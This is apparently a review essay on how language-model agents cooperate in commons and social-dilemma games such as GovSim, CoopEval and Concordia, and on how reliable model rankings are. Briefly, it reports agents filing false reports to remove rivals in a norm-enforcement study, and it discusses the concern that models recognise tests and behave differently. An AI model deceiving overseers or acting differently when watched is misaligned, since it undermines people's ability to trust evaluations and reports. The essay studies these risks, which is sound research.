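*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* uses GovSim-SelfGovern, the variant of the GovSim lake in which each fisher needs seven units of fish a round to stay in the game. The game's designer, Gregory Rehm, also gave the agents a legislature. After each harvest, the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short Python program. A law can cap catches, fine heavy fishers, move savings between agents, spend from a common treasury or remove a member from the group.

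The harness first tests the program on a copy of the game. Voters then see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, such as "Kate: REMOVED from the game". If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

Games last up to 12 rounds, under one of three levels of scarcity.

| Setting | Capacity of the lake | Sustainable harvest | Needed by five agents |
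|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | stays at 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | falls from 100 to 65 | falls to 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | falls from 100 to 56 | falls to 28 | 35 |

Under duress, the sustainable harvests average 35 units over the whole game, enough for all five agents to survive if they save the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the sustainable harvests total less than five agents need. The shrunken lake can sustain a harvest of exactly 28 units, enough for only four agents, so the group must lose a member or find food elsewhere.

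Rehm used two measures of survival. The stricter one counts a run as a success if it lasts all 12 rounds and nobody starves. The looser one requires only that at least one agent is left after 12 rounds. Removal by law does not count as starvation, so a group that expels four of its five members still passes the stricter test if the remaining member survives all 12 rounds.

Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral each played five games in every condition. In each game, one model played all five fishers. Each percentage in the next table therefore covers 40 games.

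| Setting | Nobody starved: no laws | Nobody starved: laws | Anyone left: no laws | Anyone left: laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% | 20.0% | 25.0% |

When fish were ample, self-government seems to have helped, but the evidence for a general benefit is weak. In 40 matched pairs of runs, the group with laws did better in 12 and worse in three. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance 3.5% of the time (p = .035). However, this was one of six comparisons, and running more tests makes a chance finding more likely. Correcting for that raises p to .211. Much of the gain came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which succeeded in none of its five runs without laws and in four of its five runs with them.

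Under fatal scarcity, laws barely helped. Only one of the 40 groups that could legislate got through without starvation.

### Equal scores by different routes

Rehm then tried three separate changes under fatal scarcity: letting the agents use extended reasoning, starting the treasury with 100 units, and allowing one agent (the "dictator") to enact laws without a vote.

| Fatal scarcity, with laws | Nobody starved | Laws enacted per run | Agents left, in runs that lasted |
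|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 2.5% | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 10.6 | 2.2 |
| Stocked treasury | 27.5% | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury each produced 11 successes in 40 runs. With extended reasoning, all 11 successful groups had shrunk. The agents proposed removal laws about as often as before (156 compared with 147), but they passed 47 of them instead of five.

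This fits the earlier explanation that reasoning helps agents work out which action benefits them. In a separate test, five models voted on the same removal laws with reasoning off and on. Reasoning raised approval by 14 percentage points under fatal scarcity, where a smaller group could survive, and lowered it by two points under abundance, where removing somebody had no benefit.

The treasury helped by adding food. Five agents together fall seven units short each round, or 84 units if the shortage lasts the whole game, so the treasury's 100 units are enough. Ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. But the harness never released the food automatically, so the agents had to write a working law to distribute it. GPT-5.4 Nano's groups never produced a valid proposal and lost all five runs with the treasury untouched. A Mistral Small 4 group passed a law to top up poor members'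 savings but forgot to subtract the amount from the treasury. The trial run didn't reveal the error because nobody needed help yet, and the harness later cancelled every transfer made under the law.

### Why removal laws failed at the vote

Agents without extended reasoning often proposed removing members but rarely approved it. Across the three settings, they voted on 2,171 proposals. About 35% of proposed catch limits passed, compared with about 2% (6 of 366) of proposed laws that would have immediately removed a named agent.

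Under fatal scarcity, 91 of the 118 removal laws would have expelled two or more members, often including the agent proposing the law. Agents facing removal voted for these laws only 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed did so only 18% of the time. The one such law that passed expelled four of the group's five members, and three of those four voted for it. With one fisher left on the lake, that group was the only ordinary one to finish without starvation.

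When one agent could legislate alone, all 32 removal laws took effect but only 15% of runs succeeded, so the vote was not the only obstacle. These dictators also enacted few laws overall, and a law that removes an agent after the stock has collapsed comes too late to help.

To see what voters objected to, Rehm took a law from one of the games and changed the stock level at which it would remove an agent. In one version, the law would remove an agent immediately, and the ballot named that agent. In another, it would remove an agent only if the stock later fell to ten units, and the ballot named no one. Approval was 8% for the immediate version and 55% for the deferred one.

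The voters generally understood what they were approving. Two-thirds of those who saw a summary of the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons. Showing voters the full program instead of the summary lowered approval of the two versions to 4% and 35%, but a gap remained.

Rehm concludes that the form of a choice affects what agents enact more than their ethical beliefs do. But part of the gap may be sensible, because a deferred removal may never happen. In the live games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 enacted laws that named a victim, but only 24 of the 66 that did not.

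A follow-up gives clearer evidence of self-protection because it still deferred the removal and varied only whether the ballot named the agent to be removed. Approval fell from 54% to 15% when the ballot named the voter, but only from 56% to 51% when it named another agent.

The wording around the ballot mattered even more. Rehm had the models vote on a law that removed one named agent, varying the note at the start of the prompt. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time with no note, 91% with a note about duty to the community and 2.5% with a note about self-interest. In the abstract, Rehm attributes this swing to a single sentence, but each note has four. The duty note also includes praise for removal laws and a promise that sacrifice "will be rewarded", and Rehm treats its effect as an upper bound. Since the notes tell the agents what to value, the swing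 shows how readily they adopt an assigned goal, but not which goal they would have without one.

### Four ways to make cooperation pay

With a legislature, the agents themselves have to find a rule that works. *CoopEval*, which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead tests four arrangements that game theorists already know can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players.

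Take the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma. Both players get two points if both cooperate and one if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets three and the other gets nothing. In a single game, defecting always earns a point more, whatever the other player does. Each arrangement changes that calculation:

- Repetition has the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points. Defecting now earns three points, followed by an expected four from mutual defection, or seven in total.
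- Reputation gives you a new partner each round, who can see how you behaved before. If future partners punish a bad record, the same sum applies.
- A mediator plays for anyone who asks it to, following a public plan. It might cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. If your partner delegates, you get two points by delegating and at most one by playing for yourself. If your partner doesn't, the mediator defects for you, so you lose nothing by having delegated.
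- A contract moves points between players. If a defector must pay the other player two points, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1 instead of two. Cooperating against a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2 instead of one, so cooperation is now better in both cases.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four can support full cooperation among rational players, though the first two require another round to be likely enough. None of the four guarantees cooperation, because universal defection also remains stable.

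The experiment covered the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and a pricing game in which each seller gains by undercutting the other. The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played in every combination and made more than 50,000 decisions. In the games with mediators or contracts, the agents proposed options and voted for one before playing.

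On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average score, equal mix of models | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
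| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With no arrangement in place, the newer models defected consistently, usually in every trial. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its money in about 80% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was on or off. But every agent had instructions to maximize its own points, which in a one-shot dilemma means defecting. The results therefore show that the models can follow a selfish goal, but they are weak evidence of how the models would act without one.

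The ranking of the arrangements is more informative, because every agent had the same selfish instruction under every arrangement. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that contracts and mediators did best because they are easy to understand. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator an agent only has to decide whether to delegate. An agent using reputation has to interpret a record and guess what it predicts. Under reputation, agents mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their decisions, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

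Tewolde also cautions that the experiment compared particular implementations. Zhu and colleagues' work on gossip supports this caution, since DeepSeek-V3.1 nearly always donated in the open-ended version of the experiment. The design of a reputation system may therefore matter as much as having one.

The last column of the table shows the results of a simulation in which users switch to whichever model earns the most. The agents don't learn, so only the mix of models changes. Without an arrangement, selection drives out GPT-4o, the one model that still cooperates. With a mediator, selection also works against GPT-4o, because it often fails to delegate even when delegating is the better choice. GPT-4o therefore looked the most willing to cooperate when doing so lowered its own payoff, but among the least competent at cooperating when it would have benefited.

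### Leaders, shared norms and reports

A leader can influence a group without contracts or binding laws. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave eight agents a lake where the growth of the fish stock varied at random. Before each harvest, candidates with different personas wrote policies and the other agents elected one of them. The winner's policy went into everyone's prompt, but each agent still chose its own catch.

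Across the three models tested, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more than groups without a leader and survived 128.6% longer. For GPT-4o, much depended on who led.

| GPT-4o groups of eight | Cycles survived, of 6 | Total harvest | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.9 | 118 | 0.76 |
| Appointed leader, competitive | 1.1 | 101 | 0.78 |
| Appointed leader, prosocial | 5.8 | 221 | 0.97 |
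| Elected leader | 4.5 | 179 | 0.79 |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than elections on all three measures, and a permanent competitive leader did slightly worse than no leader on the first two. Elections probably helped because voters rarely chose competitive candidates. Elections reduced equality because losing candidates still fished, and competitive ones took more than twice as much as prosocial ones.

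The comparison also changes two things at once, the election and the agents' personas. In groups with elections, half the agents were candidates with personas, and the altruistic and prosocial ones caught less than the sustainable share on average. Some of the benefit may have come from these agents' restraint rather than from the vote. Faulkner and colleagues could separate the two effects by keeping the same personas and choosing the winning policy at random.

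Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of voting more cleanly in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their ten fishers aren't given a formula linking effort to reward, but each sees what the others did and earned and can imitate those who did well. The group also votes each round on a written community policy, such as keeping fishing effort at 0.6 or lower. A run ends when a fisher starves, the stock collapses, or 50 rounds have passed.

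The researchers removed imitation (copying successful neighbours), voting or both for three models. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only imitation 17.6, and those with only voting 27.1. The paper's overall average implies about 23 rounds for groups with both, so adding imitation to voting may have shortened survival. An agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock collapses, and by then others may have copied it.

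A shared policy helps little if the group votes for a bad one, and the benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups running DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-32B averaged 32.3.

Rules can also rely on agents to report offenders. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) mixed compliant and untrustworthy agents in a fishery and let any agent report another for breaking the fishing rules. The simplest system removed every reported agent. Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by how well it removed offenders without removing compliant agents, and a score of 1 was equivalent to removing agents at random.

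With agents that had become untrustworthy through unrelated training, the simplest system scored 3.1. The best, which gave less weight to agents with a record of false reports, scored 7.7. With agents instructed to win by any means, the simplest system scored 0.8, worse than random, because so many reports were false. The best score was 1.9, from a system that lowered an agent's credibility further with each false report.

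The agents with the unrelated training reported mostly accurately in the fishery, but filed many false reports in two simulated markets with the same reporting system. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to incentives. Removing a heavy fisher leaves more fish for everyone else, so a selfish agent gains by reporting accurately. In a market, it gains by removing any competitor, honest or not. The settings differ in other ways too, but an experimenter who saw only the fishery would have judged these agents' reports fairly trustworthy.

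### How much of a trait belongs to the setting

Rehm's results for individual models allow a rough answer. Each entry below is the number of runs, out of five, that lasted 12 rounds without starvation.

| Model | Ample fish, no laws | Ample fish, laws | Scarcity, laws | Scarcity, reasoning | Scarcity, dictator | Scarcity, treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
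| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under fatal scarcity, the two GPT models did best with extended reasoning, Qwen 3.5 122B with a dictator, and Qwen 3.5 Flash with a treasury. In the four scarcity columns, differences between the models' averages account for about 18% of the variation, and differences between the columns' averages for about 13%. The other 68% comes from particular pairings of model and rules. With five runs per entry, probably only about a fifth of that 68% is chance, so survival under scarcity in this game depends mostly on the combination of model and rules.

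GPT-4o's willingness to contribute in public goods games also varies with the setup. Its contribution rate ranged from 96% to 33% in Li and Shirado's game, depending on how long it reasoned, and was about 20% in *CoopEval*. In both studies, each point contributed returned half a point to the giver, so the incentive was the same. The number of players differed, and *CoopEval* also asked for reasoning and told the agents to maximize their own points. Because the differences are this large, a contribution rate describes a model together with its prompt and can't be used as a measure of the model's generosity.

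Some differences between models persist when the setting changes. With ample fish, Mistral Large 3 almost never exceeded the sustainable harvest, but its agents caught so little that, without laws, more than three of the five starved in the average run. Laws did not fix this, and no run with ample fish passed the stricter test. In Gupta and colleagues' faster-growing lake, the choice of model explained 28% of the variation in survival, while starting the agents with altruistic or selfish maxims explained only 2%. DeepSeek-R1's groups often reached the 50-round limit there, while those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds, whichever maxims they started with. In the slower-growing lake, the choice of model explained only 6% of the variation.

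## What a ranking of models in these games can show

In GovSim's published ranking, GPT-4o comes first with a survival rate of 53.3%, followed by Claude-3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Each figure comes from 15 runs, so GPT-4o survived in only two more runs than GPT-4-turbo. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, and the order also changes depending on which score is used and which other players are in the group.

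### A lead of two runs

A survival rate from 15 runs is an estimate of the rate a model would have over thousands of runs. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far off such an estimate might be. If a share *p* of *n* runs survived, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Model | Runs survived, of 15 | Survival rate | 95% interval |
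|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 53% | 30–75% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 7 | 47% | 25–70% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6 | 40% | 20–64% |
| Qwen-110B | 3 | 20% | 7–45% |
| GPT-4 (original version) | 1 | 7% | 1–30% |
| Each of the other 11 versions | 0 | 0% | 0–20% |

The intervals for the top three models overlap heavily. A similar calculation gives a range of −20 to +43 percentage points for the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, so either could be the better model. If they were equally good, a gap of at least two runs would appear about 58% of the time.

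An experimenter would need about 220 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 53% and 40%. Those runs would have cost up to $3,500 at the prices Piatti and colleagues list for a full simulated year. The researchers spent $1,500 on commercial models in the entire study.

The intervals also wrongly treat the 15 runs as independent. The five runs of each story share the same prompts, and a model at temperature zero tends to repeat itself. GPT-4-turbo, for example, survived all five runs on the lake, none on the pasture and one on the river. The intervals are much too narrow for predicting how a model would do in a fourth story, because there are only three stories in the data. GPT-4o's survival rates in those three were 100%, 20% and 40%.

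### What a claim of superiority needs

Leaderboards for agents that do practical work, such as fixing software, have the same problem. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) treats ranking one agent above another as a claim that it is better, and checks whether the published data support that claim.

Huang's procedure starts with stating the estimand, the quantity the score is supposed to estimate. This requires specifying the agents' full configurations, the mix of tasks and the rule for what counts as success. Both agents must have attempted every kind of task in the mix. The gap between their scores must reach a practical margin, two percentage points by default, and its uncertainty interval must exclude zero. Anyone who compares many pairs must also allow for the greater chance of finding a false winner.

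Benchmarks rarely provide enough evidence to separate closely ranked entries. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, the ten highest-ranked entries form 45 pairs. Huang found a stable winner in five pairs and too little evidence to pick one in 39. In the remaining pair, the conclusion depended on how much weight each software project received. After a correction for making 45 comparisons, no pair had a clear winner. GovSim has 16 model versions, which form 120 pairs, and far fewer runs of each than SWE-bench Verified has problems. If all 16 were equally good, testing every pair at the usual 5% level could produce about six false winners.

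The mix of tasks matters in GovSim too. Its overall survival rate gives each story equal weight, though nobody has argued that equal weights are correct. GPT-4o survived two more runs than Claude-3 Opus on the lake and two more on the river, but three fewer on the pasture. If the pasture counted for 40% of the score and the other two stories for 30% each, the models would tie, and with any more weight on the pasture Opus would lead. GPT-4o did at least as well as GPT-4-turbo in every story, so no reweighting can reverse their order, although a few more runs might.

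A model's results also depend on configuration that its name doesn't specify. In tau2-bench, a set of simulated service tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini in the telecom section ranged from 42% to 99% across four ways of running the test. In a commons game set on a lake, a sentence in the prompt increased how long GPT-4o-mini lasted from one month to twelve.

Huang also gives an example in which the top-ranked model depended on the judge. Experts who reviewed web agents' work put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while an automatic judge running GPT-4o-mini put GPT-4o first. Most scores in commons games avoid this problem because the harness calculates them from the catches, but it arises when researchers use a language model to classify the agents' messages or motives.

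### Different scores, different winners

Claude-3 Opus ranks above GPT-4-turbo on survival rate and below it on total catch.

| Average over GovSim's three stories | Claude-3 Opus | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| Months survived | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Gain per agent, of 120 | 58.5 | 62.4 |
| Equality, of 100 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| Over-use, as published | 21.0% | 15.7% |

The river accounts for much of the reversal. GPT-4-turbo's river groups lasted 5.8 months on average and earned 55 units per agent, though only one of the five survived the year. The Opus groups lost the river immediately and earned 20 units per agent. A group that lasts eleven months does not count as surviving, but it may earn almost as much as one that lasts the full year. Neither ranking is reliable, since the published margin of error on each model's overall gain is about 22 units and the two models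 differ by only four.

One response is to combine the scores into a single number. In their study of how agents regard one another, Shen and colleagues scaled each of GovSim's measures by its maximum and calculated

*S* = 2/8 × survival time + 2/8 × survival rate + 2/8 × absence of over-use + 1/8 × gain + 1/8 × equality.

They gave double weight to the first three because those measure sustainability directly. That is reasonable for their question, which was whether changing the stated relations made a group more sustainable, but using the same score to rank models would reward extreme caution. The trained agents described earlier, which caught only two tonnes each in a year, would score 85.7 out of 100, close to the 91.5 for agents that caught 113 tonnes each. The formula also counts survival twice. A group that lasts twelve months instead of eleven gains about two points for survival time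 and another 25 for survival rate.

Two hypothetical models show how much the weights matter. Model A's agents each take three tonnes a month, and the lake lasts the year in all ten runs. Model B's agents each take ten tonnes a month. They keep this up all year in six runs, but in the other four they empty the full lake in month four.

| Percentage of the best possible score (invented) | Model A | Model B |
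|---|---|---|
| Survival time | 100 | 73 |
| Survival rate | 100 | 60 |
| Absence of over-use | 100 | 90 |
| Gain | 30 | 77 |
| Equality | 100 | 100 |
| Composite with Shen's weights | 91 | 78 |
| Composite with half the weight on gain and an eighth on each other measure | 65 | 79 |

Model A ranks first with the first set of weights and Model B with the second. Which model is better depends on what the lake represents. If nobody can restock it, Model B's loss of the lake in four runs out of ten is a disaster. If the lake is easy to replace, Model B is more useful, because its agents catch 92 tonnes each on average, compared with 36 for Model A's. More runs would make the individual scores more precise but could not show which set of weights to use.

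A composite score also needs an interval. Shen and colleagues used a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs and recalculates the result. With five runs per condition, replacing hostile attitudes with friendly ones raised Qwen-3-32B's score by 24.7 points, with an interval from −13.7 to +63.4. The same change raised GPT-4.1's score by 81.4 points, with an interval from 80.8 to 82.2. Five runs were clearly enough to detect an effect that large, but the second interval is probably too narrow. If all five runs survive, every resample contains only surviving runs, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about survival. The Wilson interval for the survival rate would still extend down to 57%.

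### One careless neighbour

In most of these rankings, each model plays with copies of itself. Curvo and colleagues put different models on the same lake to test whether a strong model could rescue a weak one. They combined DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4-turbo with GPT-4o-mini, which empties the lake in a month when it plays with copies of itself.

| Five agents on the lake | Months survived | Catch per agent (tonnes) |
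|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 20 |
| 4 GPT-4o-mini, 1 DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3 | 24 |
| 3 GPT-4o-mini, 2 DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 24 |
| 2 GPT-4o-mini, 3 DeepSeek-V3 | 6.3 | 43 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 4 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 96 |
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 119 |
| 1 GPT-4o-mini, 4 GPT-4-turbo | 3.7 | 32 |
| 5 GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 120 |

The GPT-4o-mini agents overfished in the first month, before anyone had spoken. In one published conversation, a DeepSeek agent then proposed a limit of ten tonnes each, and the GPT-4o-mini agent, which had taken 20, agreed. With four DeepSeek agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent, the fish always lasted the year. When a second GPT-4o-mini agent replaced a DeepSeek agent, the three runs lasted 3, 4 and 12 months. The figures for groups with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents are less reliable, because an average catch of 24 tonnes per agent means the group took 120 tonnes, more than a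 full lake holds. Some fish must therefore have regrown after the reported month of collapse.

Curvo and colleagues conclude that strong models can influence weak ones. The conversations support this, but the stock may also have recovered because one overfisher does less damage than five. As in the opening example, if one agent takes 20 tonnes while the others take ten, the next month's stock falls only to 80 tonnes. Running the same mixed group without a chat would show how much of the recovery came from persuasion.

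The last four rows matter most for a ranking. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4-turbo were nearly tied when each played with copies of itself. When the groups included one GPT-4o-mini agent, the DeepSeek-V3 groups lasted the full year, while the GPT-4-turbo groups lasted fewer than four months.

One possible explanation is that the GPT-4-turbo groups settled on ten tonnes each without adjusting for the smaller stock. With 80 tonnes in the lake at the start of month two, each agent could sustainably take only eight. If everyone took ten, the stock would fall to 60 tonnes at the start of month three and 20 at the start of month four, when the lake would run dry after a total catch of 36 tonnes per agent. The reported averages of 3.7 months and 32 tonnes are close to these figures. Groups of five GPT-4-turbo agents never overfished in Curvo's runs, so the usual test did not show whether they could manage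 a depleted lake.

### Mixed teams in Alem

Tessera and colleagues tested six mixed teams on the hardest setting of Alem, the survival game with joint jobs. They compared each team's scores with the average scores of its three models in single-model teams. All six mixed teams had lower coordination scores, by 3.3 percentage points on average. Five of the six had higher base scores, and the average gain across all six was 1.1 points. The researchers treat this as initial evidence because most teams had only ten runs and several shared models.

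The average of its members' scores may be too demanding a benchmark for a mixed team. If a job needs all three agents at once, the weakest can make it fail, so the team might score closer to its weakest member than to the average. But that does not explain why Gemini-3.1-Pro and two Gemma models had a coordination score of 5.0% together, when they scored 17.5%, 9.5% and 8.8% in single-model teams. The mixed team's score rose to 8.6% when the researchers rotated the roles so that Gemini was the miner instead of the warrior.

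A coordination score depends on every model in the group, so a model can also look better when it plays with different models. GPT-5.4 had a coordination score of 4.2% with copies of itself, while a team of GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-4-31B scored about 7.3%.

### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

Tests with one or two chosen partners can still fail to show how a model reacts to strangers. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest designed to address that problem. Concordia is a text-based simulation in which a software game master describes events and decides the results of the agents' actions.

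The contest had five kinds of situation: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling, workers considering a strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing short games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority. In "visitor" scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority and had to fit in with agents that followed another strategy. The 25 teams practised on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested their agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar partners.

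The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible score) to 1 (the best). Only five agents did clearly better than a baseline called the rational agent. When a situation required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour, the average agent's score fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for each requirement.

Every team had to use the same language model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, and could change only the code around it (the harness). The contest therefore ranked harnesses, whereas GovSim keeps the harness fixed and ranks models. Requiring one model kept teams from gaining an advantage by paying for a stronger one, but the results may generalize poorly to other models.

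The organizers ranked the agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and with several voting-based methods. Every method put the same three agents on top, so the leading group didn't depend on the choice of method. But all the methods used the same results, so their agreement could not show whether the order would hold in new scenarios. Several participants reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than in the final test, and Smith and colleagues suggest that these participants may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice material. Agents ranked on a public game such as GovSim's lake could be tuned too closely to that game in the same way.

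### From four players to hundreds

The order of models can also depend on group size. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made large groups practical by prompting a model once for a strategy instead of querying it every round. The model described its strategy in words and then turned it into a short program that played all 20 rounds. The researchers requested a strategy that served the group in half the prompts and one that served the player in the other half. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini produced 9,216 programs in total for three games.

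Gemini's programs were the most robust in the public goods game, where they did well even when every player had a selfish prompt. Claude's were the most robust in a game where the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. In the common-pool resource game, Gemini's programs did well in groups of four with any mixture of prompts. In groups of 64, they reached only half of the possible welfare even when every prompt favoured the group, while Claude's and GPT's programs still did well with such prompts. Someone who chose a model by its ranking in groups of four would therefore have chosen the wrong one for groups of 64.

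Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and prompt of others who earned more. Their welfare scale runs from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Most common choice in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish prompt (65% of users) |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | GPT-5.4 Mini, selfish prompt (80%) |
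| Common-pool resource | 91% | 15% | Claude Haiku 4.5, selfish prompt (38%) |

In the large public goods groups, the most popular choice earned more than its rivals within a group, but the group earned almost the minimum. An agent can therefore rank first by individual earnings even if it does the most damage when everyone adopts it.

Some of the decline in that game comes from the incentives. The multiplier is 2 at every group size, so a player who contributes a coin gets back 0.5 coins in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. The players were also anonymous and could not communicate, and each program was fixed before play began. Willis and colleagues therefore present the results as signs of risk and of differences between models, not as forecasts.

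### Familiar games and accidental cooperation

Even a precise ranking that covers many partners and group sizes may not predict how models behave outside these games. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that good behaviour in toy games is weak evidence about advanced agents in real settings. The foundation funds research on cooperation between AI systems and helped sponsor the Concordia contest, so it does not object to such experiments in general.

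One concern it raises is that models may know these classic games from their training data and repeat the approved answer without working it out. Changing the numbers would help test this. If the fish left in GovSim's lake grew by half each month instead of doubling, the sustainable catch from a full lake would fall from 50 tonnes to 33. Agents that remembered "ten tonnes each" would empty the lake in the third month, while agents that calculated would take six tonnes each.

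The essay also warns of "false reassurance". An agent that is bad at pursuing its goals may cooperate by mistake, and an observer may read this as goodwill. A later version that reasons better could then stop cooperating even though its attitude to others hasn't changed. GPT-4o illustrates this danger in *CoopEval*, where it was generous but used mediators poorly.

The foundation describes language-model agents as "not very strategic or goal-oriented". That description fits the models of 2024 and early 2025 better than newer ones, which in *CoopEval* very consistently followed an instruction to maximize their own points. More strategic models are less likely to cooperate by accident, but they add to the essay's concern that models sometimes recognize a test and behave differently. The fishing game could be easy to recognize, because a lake with five fishers named John, Kate, Jack, Emma and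 Luke does not look much like real work.

The foundation proposes instead studying specific properties of agents, such as whether an agent keeps a commitment that has come to work against its interests. Researchers would first establish how a property affects groups, then measure it with many different tasks, which makes it easier to separate the property from general reasoning ability and from the wording of one game. Researchers can still misidentify the property. The essay cites GovSim's universalization prompt as an example of a known effect, but Silverio and colleagues later attributed most of that prompt's benefit to the number it contained.

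The essay still supports using games to test predictions. If researchers think that agents with a certain property will sustain a lake, they can test this by running the game with such agents. The objection therefore applies most strongly to treating a high rank as proof that a model is safe, and much less to controlled comparisons that change one thing at a time.

### What rankings are good for

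Rankings reveal large differences. GPT-4o survived eight of its 15 GovSim runs, while 11 other model versions survived none. If GPT-4o and one of those versions were equally good, a gap that large would appear about once in 450 comparisons. The successes and failures on the lake also recurred when Curvo repeated the game. In Alem, the large gap in coordination between Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 exposed a weakness that an overall score would have partly hidden.

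A fixed test also lets researchers measure progress. In GovSim's first results, the best catch in the lake game was 109 tonnes per agent. DeepSeek-V3, an open model released months later, reached 119 under the same rules. But once several models catch nearly all of the possible 120 tonnes, the ordinary lake game can't distinguish them, and researchers need harder versions with a damaged fish stock, unfamiliar partners or changing growth rates.

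These rankings don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro are the newest large models ranked, and Alem tests coordination more than restraint. Willis's three models are small versions run with low reasoning effort. The order has changed between model generations as well as between games, so a newer model's rank can't be inferred from its predecessor's.

### What to report

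A reader can judge a ranking much more easily if the researchers publish the following:

- The exact model version, prompts, harness and reasoning setting, because a score describes all of them together.
- The rules that shape incentives, including the growth rate, the group size, whether agents know the last round, and whether they can talk before the first harvest.
- The outcome of every run, grouped by story, so that others can calculate intervals and try different weights.
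- Survival, total catch, equality and over-use as separate scores, with the formula and divisor for each. A composite can be added if its weights come with a reason.
- Reference points for the same game, such as the largest sustainable catch and the result of calculated selfish play.
- Results with other models as partners, with a partly depleted resource, and with changed numbers and wording.
- For any claim that one model is better, the size of the gap, its interval, the smallest gap that would matter in practice and the number of pairs compared.

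By that standard, GovSim would report roughly that its top-ranked model, GPT-4o, survived five of five runs on the lake, one of five on the pasture and two of five on the river. It would also report that GPT-4o's overall survival rate was 13 percentage points above GPT-4-turbo's, with an interval from −20 to +43, so it is unclear which of the two ranks higher.
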